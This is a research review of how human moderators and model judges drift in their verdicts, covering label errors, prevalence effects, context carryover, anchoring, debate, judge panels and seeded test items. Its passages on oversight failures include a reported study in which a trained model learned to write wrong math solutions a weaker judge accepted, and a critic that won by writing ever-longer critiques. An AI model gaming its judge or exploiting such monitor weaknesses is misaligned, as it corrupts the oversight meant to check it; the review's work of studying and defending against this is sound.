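P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters prefer A 90% of the time, the gap between the scores is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 82% and the gap to 1.5, but A still scores higher. Random errors reverse the order only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

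Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern after swapping up to half the labels in a public collection of human preferences. A small reward model's average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which an operator would probably not notice.

The damage still affected which answers the reward model selected. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models choose the best. The model trained with half of the labels swapped chose answers that scored no better than random ones when rated by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so they gave no sign of a problem.

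Errors in real labels seem to matter too. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model had flagged as probably wrong, then trained chatbots directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. Their win rate against the starting version rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on one dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% on another. The label errors could have come from haste or misunderstanding as easily as from changed standards.

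Repetition would shift a rater's judgment toward the claims she had seen before. If she became more willing to accept all claims by the same amount, the change would mostly cancel out when she compared two answers. But if she had often seen the false claim in one answer and never the true claim in the other, only the false claim would become more believable to her. Among the TaskUs moderators, one earlier exposure raised a headline's rating by much less than the average gap between true and false headlines. A shift of that size could change the result of a close comparison but would seldom affect an easy one.

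Wrong labels also did the most harm when they fell on close comparisons. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped those with the largest gaps.

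## Does a run of similar verdicts bias the next one?

An overseer's verdicts can drift even if her beliefs stay the same. A moderator who has just removed forty hoaxes may judge the next post differently than she would have at the start of her shift, even though none of the forty persuaded her. The earlier posts can change what she counts as a hoax, how often she expects to find one, or how willing she is to give the same answer again. Earlier verdicts can also influence a model judge if they are still in its context.

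### When violations become rare or common

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of a second group, for whom the share stayed at 50%, did not change.

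More complex judgments shifted in the same direction. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to an overseer's work, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The shift was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to judge the same colour the same way throughout. It shrank but did not disappear when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent students.

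Students also became less likely to call a dot blue as the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. A moderator whose queue fills with false claims might therefore let more borderline claims through without finding any of them more believable. However, this experiment had only 22 usable participants, and the share of blue dots never exceeded half.

Later work suggests the effect is real but not universal. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found small effects in the same direction when people judged which symptoms amount to a mental illness. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments on body size in which the effect appeared for women's bodies but not men's.

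### Missed targets

Research on security and medical screening had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated baggage check in which volunteers missed considerably more guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did.

To explain the conflict, Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task with 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue if they had feedback and more dots blue if they did not. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others barely changed, so both effects were shifts in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

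The researchers suggest that people track different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, a person may notice only that she is answering "no" more often, and compensate by answering "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, she learns that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes more cautious.

That caution can be a sensible way to get more answers right. Suppose an observer is looking for targets, and c is positive when she is reluctant to report one. In the standard signal detection model, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

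c = log((1 − p) / p) / d'

where p is the share of items that are targets and log is the natural logarithm. When half of the items are targets, the best threshold is 0. A moderator with a d' of 1.68 then catches 80% of false claims and gets 80% of her verdicts right. If only 10% of claims are false, the best threshold is 1.31. She now gets 92% of her verdicts right but catches only 32% of the false claims. A company that pays for accuracy alone would be rewarding her for missing most of what it wants her to find.

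Expertise reduces this effect but does not remove it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups called fewer cells abnormal when abnormal cells became rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted much.

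The threshold could also persist after the conditions that produced it changed. Twelve novices worked with feedback until abnormal cells were rare, then moved to a new block without feedback in which half the cells were abnormal. They kept their strict threshold throughout. A moderator who moves from a queue with few violations to one with many may similarly keep missing them for some time.

It is hard to predict which way a working moderator would shift. The Facebook moderator described earlier had about 4% of his decisions audited, so he worked mostly without feedback, like the participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments. But he probably knew roughly how common violations were, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew that targets were rare became more cautious even without feedback.

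### Leaning against the last decision

The order of cases can affect verdicts even if the mix of cases stays the same. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied consecutive decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making* describes the bias as slight.

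The proposed cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is unlikely to occur by chance. An asylum judge who has just approved two strong applications may expect the third to be weak before reading it. Consistent with this, the bias was stronger after longer streaks. It was also stronger when similar cases followed each other closely, and among people with less experience or weaker incentives to be accurate.

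Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks weak because the one before it was strong. Either cause would make a moderator more lenient after a run of hoaxes. The bias could be hard to detect from her overall removal rate, because in an evenly mixed queue extra removals after approvals would offset the extra approvals after removals.

### A model judge with its earlier verdicts in view

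Operators often pass many items through one conversation with a model judge because it costs less than starting a new one for each. In *AMEL*, published in May 2026 and revised in June, Temkit Sid-Ali tested how this affects verdicts. Twelve models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. "Yes" always meant approval. Each question had 21 test items, with seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

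The models judged every item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items. Temkit constructed these exchanges so that the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times, for 84,088 responses in total.

The main results were:

- The average shift from the fresh-context answers was 5.4 percentage points, and it was statistically reliable in ten of the twelve models.
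- The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons: 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals.
- The average shift was 13.5 points when a model's answers in the fresh context were closely split, and 4.1 points when they were unanimous.
- The shift was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50.

The last result differs from many-shot prompting, where more demonstrations keep strengthening a behaviour. The result may not hold for every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of answering "yes" to the code question rose further when the number of exchanges increased from 5 to 50, by 4 points after mostly "no" verdicts and 13 points after mostly "yes" verdicts. Temkit did not test fewer than five exchanges, so one or two might have the same effect.

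### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit concludes that a judge moves towards the verdict that dominates its history, and that rejections pull about 1.5 times as hard as approvals. If so, a judge that keeps rejecting items would become harsher. The published figures point the other way. The study defines the shift as

shift = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | fresh context)

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or evenly mixed one, so a negative shift after a mostly-"no" history means the judge answered "no" less often. The table restates the results as changes in approval. The figures for borderline items come from the study's statistical model.

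| Earlier verdicts | Published shift | Change in approval, all items | Change in approval, borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −11.3 points | +11.3 points | +21 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | −10.1 points | +10.1 points | +16 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points | +5.3 points | +4 points |

Approval rose after all three kinds of history, by an average of about 9 points. The 5.4-point figure is smaller because it averages two falls in "no" with a rise in "yes". All three are shifts toward approval, but the falls and the rise partly cancel.

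Other results in the study fit this reading. Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly in two models and found that it rose after both kinds of one-sided history. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate in all ten fresh contexts. After ten exchanges with mostly "no" verdicts, it judged the comment appropriate all ten times.

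The evidence suggests that a judge becomes more accepting after a run of rejections. The models' approval of borderline items rose most after mostly bad items and least after mostly good ones. This pattern looks like a contrast effect. A borderline comment may seem mild after a series of threats and hate speech, but less acceptable after a series of polite comments.

Approval also rose after mixed and mostly positive histories, which contrast can't explain. One possible reason is that the earlier verdicts were correct and showed the models how strict to be. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% on the code items, although a third of them were meant to be clearly good. Approval of clearly bad items barely changed after a history, so some of the extra approvals may have corrected for excessive strictness.

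This is difficult to confirm because borderline items have no agreed answer. Five outside raters also agreed only weakly on which code items were good, borderline or bad, and the verdicts changed most on code. The study shows that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that they make a judge less accurate. A working judge's history would also contain its own mistakes, which Temkit did not test.

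The models might also have become more likely to answer "yes" to any question, rather than to approve. Temkit reversed the code question for two models, asking whether the code should be rejected, but compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. With 21 items per model, none of the differences was reliable.

### How much is chance?

Some of the 15.3% of majority verdicts that changed would have changed without any history, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The best way to measure this would have been to run the fresh-context condition twice and count how many majorities changed between the two runs. *AMEL* does not report that count, but it reports how much the fresh-context answers varied, which allows a rough estimate.

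There were 7,079 comparisons with at least five usable answers from the fresh context. The estimates below are deliberately generous to chance:

- In 6,203 comparisons, those answers were unanimous. A second set of ten would have the opposite majority less than 1% of the time.
- In 444, there was slight disagreement, and chance might reverse the majority about 6% of the time.
- In 432, the answers were more closely split. Chance might reverse the majority up to half of the time.

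Together these rates would produce about 270 changed verdicts, or just under 4% of the comparisons, so most of the 15.3% is probably not sampling noise. The estimate is less certain for the other 1,308 comparisons, which had fewer than five usable fresh-context answers. Each set of fresh-context answers was also the baseline for up to twelve comparisons, so one unusual set could have produced several changed verdicts.

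Temkit estimates that if a system reviewed 10,000 items, earlier verdicts would change about 1,500 of the later ones. Even apart from sampling noise, that is probably too high for most queues, because a third of the test items were borderline by design. An operator whose items are mostly clear-cut should see fewer changes.

### The order of items

Temkit also tested whether the position of biased exchanges matters. Two models saw 50 exchanges about code, five biased towards "no" and 45 evenly mixed. The shift was −36 points when the five came first, −39 when they came last and −38 when they were spread out. Temkit concludes that any five biased exchanges are enough to produce the full effect.

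The mixed exchanges alone can explain this result. In another part of the study, the same two models shifted by −30 and −45 points on the same items after 50 evenly mixed exchanges, an average of −37.5. The five biased exchanges seem to have added almost nothing, so their position could hardly matter.

A separate test replaced the 50 mixed exchanges with trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The shifts shrank to −5 and −18 points. This suggests most of the effect comes from the earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation.

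Two further tests were closer to normal use. Three models judged all 21 items for a question in one conversation, with their own answers left in the context. In one test, the items ran from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit describes this as a possible self-reinforcing drift, but says the test cannot distinguish drift from an unbiased response to worsening items.

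Verdicts showed little sign of drift when compared with those given in fresh contexts. The good-to-bad order moved them by an average of only 1.5 points, which was not statistically reliable, though opposite shifts at the start and end could have cancelled out. In the second version, which alternated good and bad items, the share of "no" answers did not rise steadily with position, but the average shift was 11.6 points.

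Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. If that is too expensive, an operator could use fresh contexts only for items on which the model is uncertain. Temkit's last resort is to shuffle the items and balance good and bad ones within each batch.

Fresh contexts remove the history altogether, so the case for them doesn't depend on which way the verdicts moved. They cost more because the provider can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. They also don't make a judge accurate, and a judge that is too strict will be equally strict with every item. The evidence for balancing batches is much weaker, because the balanced order produced the larger average shift.

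### An earlier score for the same item

A judge may also see an earlier verdict on the item it is judging. In many systems, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it until the score is high enough. Each new request to the judge may include the previous score.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores act as anchors. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

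The researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts stayed the same, but the prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, since a text that had passed would not return for revision. The table compares the prompt with an earlier score to the prompt with no history.

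| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points (not reliable) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (not reliable) | +4.2 points (not reliable) |

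Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, although the change was tiny for Llama-3.3-70B. With 185,271 valid responses, the averages for these 20 texts are precise. They are a less certain guide to other texts, since there were only five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The effect was much weaker on code reviews than on the other three types.

In *AMEL*, a history of rejecting other items made judges more accepting, while here a failing score for the same item made judges stricter. These results are compatible because a bad item makes the next one look better by comparison, while a bad score for the current item looks like evidence against it. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither tested both effects together.

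The earlier score should have had little effect on the new verdict, because the note described the text as a revision and the score applied to a previous draft. Some caution about a text that failed before is still reasonable, since the models had no information showing that the earlier scores were random.

It is also unclear how much the value of the earlier score mattered. Without any history, GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing a 5 with 93% probability. When the prompt included an earlier score, it gave a 4 with almost 100% probability, whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The first result looks like a general reaction to learning that a text had failed, and the second is closer to ordinary anchoring. The attempt number could also have contributed, since it appeared only in the prompts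 with an earlier score. Testing earlier scores above the pass mark would show whether they raise ratings.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories: compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older model had classified about half of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 then reclassified them, with and without an earlier label in view.

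GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. A second reviewer that sees the first reviewer's answer may therefore catch far fewer of the first reviewer's mistakes.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers attached a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the label, it changed 17 to the wrong label shown (10.18%, 95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%). A few of these might have changed on a rerun anyway, but the share of all its answers that matched the wrong label also rose, from 11.4% to 18.7%.

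### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. They instructed the judge either to analyse each criterion separately before scoring or to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. The table shows the average scores for one summary.

| Instruction | No history | Earlier score in view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
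| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect. Step-by-step analysis increased it, because it raised the score without a history and left the score with a history almost unchanged. It also used 18% more tokens.

Under the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher. With the warning, this relationship almost disappeared, but showing any earlier score still lowered the rating by nearly half a point. A developer who compared only high and low earlier scores would miss that drop and conclude that the warning had worked.

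The warning also raised the average score with a history from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark, by making the judge more generous overall. That would let through more weak texts as well as more good ones.

The warning did better on the business messages. Among those that the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest loss is still possible. With the warning, GPT-4.1 changed 7 of 163 correct answers to the wrong label, compared with 17 of 167 under the standard prompt and 20 of 149 with step-by-step analysis.

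The warning was less successful on the older model's mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them without the old label and 22.5% with it. The warning helped, since GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3% under the standard prompt, but the old label still prevented some corrections.

An operator would therefore have to test a warning on each model and task before relying on it. Leaving the earlier score or label out of the prompt is simpler and does not depend on the judge following an instruction to ignore what it has read.

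## How can a review protocol prevent or catch drift?

A warning to ignore earlier scores helped GPT-4.1 on one task and failed on another, so an operator can't rely on instructions alone. The operator can also change how the review is organised: who presents arguments to the overseer, how many overseers vote, which reports count as separate evidence, and how often someone compares the verdicts with known answers.

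### Hearing the other side

Many of the shifts described so far, in moderators and research agents, followed exposure to one-sided material. An obvious remedy is to have someone argue the opposite case.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

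Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. The advocates could quote from the story, and a tool checked their quotations. The judges chose the right answer this often:

| Judges | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
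| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent. When the judges heard from consultants instead, greater persuasiveness lowered their accuracy.

Debate may have helped here mainly by supplying quotations from a text the judges couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and in most of them the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the judge had all the information, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

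Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is also easy to beat, because a judge who trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. They therefore ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer. Judges found the consultant just as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. The judges were much better at rejecting its wrong choices when an opponent was present.

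### Debate with human judges

Human overseers often already have an opinion about the claims they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. The sceptics improved under both methods, with no statistically reliable gap between the two. People who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant, the only advocate they heard, argued for a falsehood.

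In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks because that group started with lower accuracy. It finished only 9 points above the consultancy group, and chance could easily produce that gap with groups of 92 and 80 people, the sizes inferred from the percentages.

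In ordinary use, an overseer faces a model that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated this with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Debate has shown fairly encouraging results in people, especially in protecting correct beliefs against a one-sided case. But each task in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, while TikTok's target gave moderators 21 seconds per video. Debate would therefore be practical for appeals and disputed claims, but too slow for every item in a queue.

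### Debate with model judges

Model judges respond less consistently. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides and recorded how often various judges were right before and after reading the debate:

| Judge | Before | After | Reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
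| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew the answers to most questions. One side of every debate argues for a falsehood, so a judge that starts at 90% accuracy can gain at most 10 points from hearing both sides and could lose many more.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when debate helps. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared the procedure with and without the critic, using five combinations of models.

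The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving the critique. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single critique may therefore give most of the benefit without the later rounds, as long as the critic is better than the judge and the judge still checks what it reads. Five combinations are too few to show that this holds generally.

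A judge's verdicts can also become less accurate when the judge itself doesn't change. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on math problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The judge's weights stayed fixed, but its verdicts became less accurate during training because the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

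Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic misled the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

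### Adding more judges

Another common safeguard is to take a vote. Suppose k judges each score an item, the variance of one judge's error is s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of the error in their average score is

s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the judges' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging five judges reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's variance, s². If the errors are correlated at r = 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68 s², so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

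The formula covers only errors that differ from item to item. If repetition makes every judge rate familiar claims half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high, however many judges there are.

Researchers have measured r in several panels of model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges choosing between two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

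| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The strongest models shared the most errors even though they came from different companies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people.

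Copies of one model are even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of identical Qwen3 judges on one test. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent either.

A panel often does little or no better than its best member. A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was 77.7% accurate on one dataset, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 84.2%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found no gain from a majority vote of five. The panel in *SynthAVE* was an exception and did better than any of its members.

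These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because an operator without labelled examples doesn't know which judge is best. A panel at least protects her from choosing the worst one, but only for errors that its members don't share.

Adding judges that are weaker but more independent has mixed results. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a harder dataset about safety, the larger panel did better, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

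### Voting and discussion

Letting judges talk to each other can make a panel less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false background belief, then had groups of three discuss a debate until they agreed. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges who began in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that used a mixture of models and did not have to agree.

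Among people, discussion after a debate made almost no difference to accuracy. Voting also added little. After the debate, group votes were right 62.5% of the time, while individuals in the same experiments were right about 61% of the time. Group accuracy was 43.1% before the debate, so nearly all of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Giving more weight to confident voters raised group accuracy to 65.3%.

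### Five reports on the same evidence

Judges can make the same mistake because they have similar training or have read the same thing. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied the second case with 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, they prepared a feed of true posts that suggested it but didn't establish it. One feed about the Sydney siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

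Five copies of a model each read the feed and wrote a report before they knew which rumour was being tested. They then said whether the feed supported the rumour. Twelve of the fourteen models did so more than 65% of the time. The researchers tried two ways of catching the error:

- When a rumour needed at least three of the five votes, the panels still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models.
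- When a separate judge read the feed and all five reports, it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

The vote had little chance of working, because the five analysts were the same model with the same evidence. The judge had the original posts and could have detected the gap, but it was a small model, and a stronger one might have done better. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the acceptance rate measures all unsupported conclusions, not only false ones. No post repeated the rumour, so removing repeated messages would not have helped.

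### Counting each source once

Source tracing treats reports as separate evidence only if they have separate origins. The operator, or a program, records what each report is based on, groups those with a common origin, and counts each group once. Shared quotations, links and mistakes can reveal a copy. This would prevent the error in the first section's example, where an overseer mistook five copies for independent reports and became far too sure of a claim.

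Tracing can cause the opposite error if it merges reports that only look related. In the double-counting experiment described earlier, telling two large models to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. Tracing also can't help when a single source is misleading. In the shared-feed study, it would correctly count the five reports as one, but one feed was enough to produce the error.

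Hu and colleagues suggest recording which statements come from a source and which connections an agent has added. They tested part of this idea with a monitor that warned models when a feed promoted a claim that no single post established. With these warnings and the option to answer "uncertain", the models' decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

Much of that gain could come from general caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and any refusal to accept a rumour counted as correct, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 66%. Models using the monitor scored 68% to 77% on feeds with invented names, and lower on the original feeds. The monitor also found no directly supporting post for 61% of the true claims, so it could raise many false alarms about claims that need several pieces of evidence.

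### Seeded items

All of these arrangements can fail without anyone noticing, so an operator also needs a way to measure drift. One way is to mix seeded items, which have known correct verdicts, into the normal work without announcing them. Seeded items test whether the moderator's verdicts are correct, while an ordinary audit may only measure whether the moderator and the auditor agree.

To find out what is changing, an operator needs true and false items, and some of each should repeat claims the overseer has already seen. She can then compare acceptance rates from one period to the next:

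- If acceptance rises for repeated false claims but not for new ones, repetition is the likely cause.
- If it rises for true and false claims alike, the overseer's threshold has probably shifted.
- If it rises for new and repeated false claims but not for true ones, the overseer has become worse at telling them apart, perhaps through tiredness.

The operator should randomly assign items to periods and randomly choose which ones to repeat. Otherwise, a harder batch in March could look like a decline in the overseer's performance.

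Test items can affect the moderators they measure, because each repeated falsehood adds to the exposure that the operator is worried about. Revealing the right answer afterwards would correct the falsehood, but this feedback can make people miss more violations when violations are rare. One compromise is to withhold the answers until the measurement period ends. Moderators may also learn to recognise the test items and take more care with them.

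### How many items it takes

Small changes are hard to detect. To compare two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in accepted falsehoods takes about 1,060 false items per period, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1211 / 0.0009. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. A rise from 5% to 15% would take only about 140 items per period.

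At TikTok's target of 172 videos an hour, a moderator would need just over six hours to review 1,060 items, or about 4% of a month's work. For the Facebook moderator who made about 1,500 decisions a week, they would take about 18%. Pooling a team's results means each person reviews fewer items, but the average could then hide one moderator's drift.

To show that repetition caused the rise, the operator needs more items, because she has to compare the change in acceptance of repeated false claims with the change for new ones. If acceptance of repeated false claims rises from 5% to 8% while acceptance of new ones stays at 5%, she needs about 1,900 of each kind in each period.

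Model judges are much easier to test than human reviewers. An operator can give a judge the same item twice, once in its normal working context and once in a fresh one, so differences in difficulty between items don't affect the comparison. If the judge rejects 4% of false items in the fresh context but accepts them in the working one, and does the reverse for 1%, about 430 false items are enough to detect the difference. The judge won't remember the test unless the system saves the conversation.

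Seeded items can also reveal mistakes that several judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such mistakes and to choose how to combine the judges' votes. They used 100 labelled examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight factuality datasets, and chose ordinary majority voting every time. A hundred examples would be far too few to detect a three-point drift.

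### Tests for noise and carryover

A judge can also be tested without labelled answers by giving it two identical responses, which it should call a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call the failure to do so "dark current", after the weak signal that a light sensor produces in total darkness.

In the main experiment, two models compared 102 pairs of identical responses under each of two sets of instructions, and never preferred either copy. A judge that wrongly preferred one copy about 2.9% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 102 pairs, so the result only makes higher error rates unlikely. In a later run, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy in 2 of 102 pairs, and its true error rate could be as high as 6%.

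A judge that answers "tie" to everything would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also checked whether each judge chose the better of two different responses. Under stricter instructions, Qwen2.5-32B still made no errors on identical pairs but chose the better response only 59% of the time, compared with 82% under neutral instructions. In a larger test, another judge passed both checks overall but chose the preferred response in only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions. An operator should therefore look at results for each type of task, not only the average.

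A carryover test asks whether one item affects the verdict on the next. The operator arranges the items so that each kind follows every other kind equally often. With four kinds of item, A to D, four sequences are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

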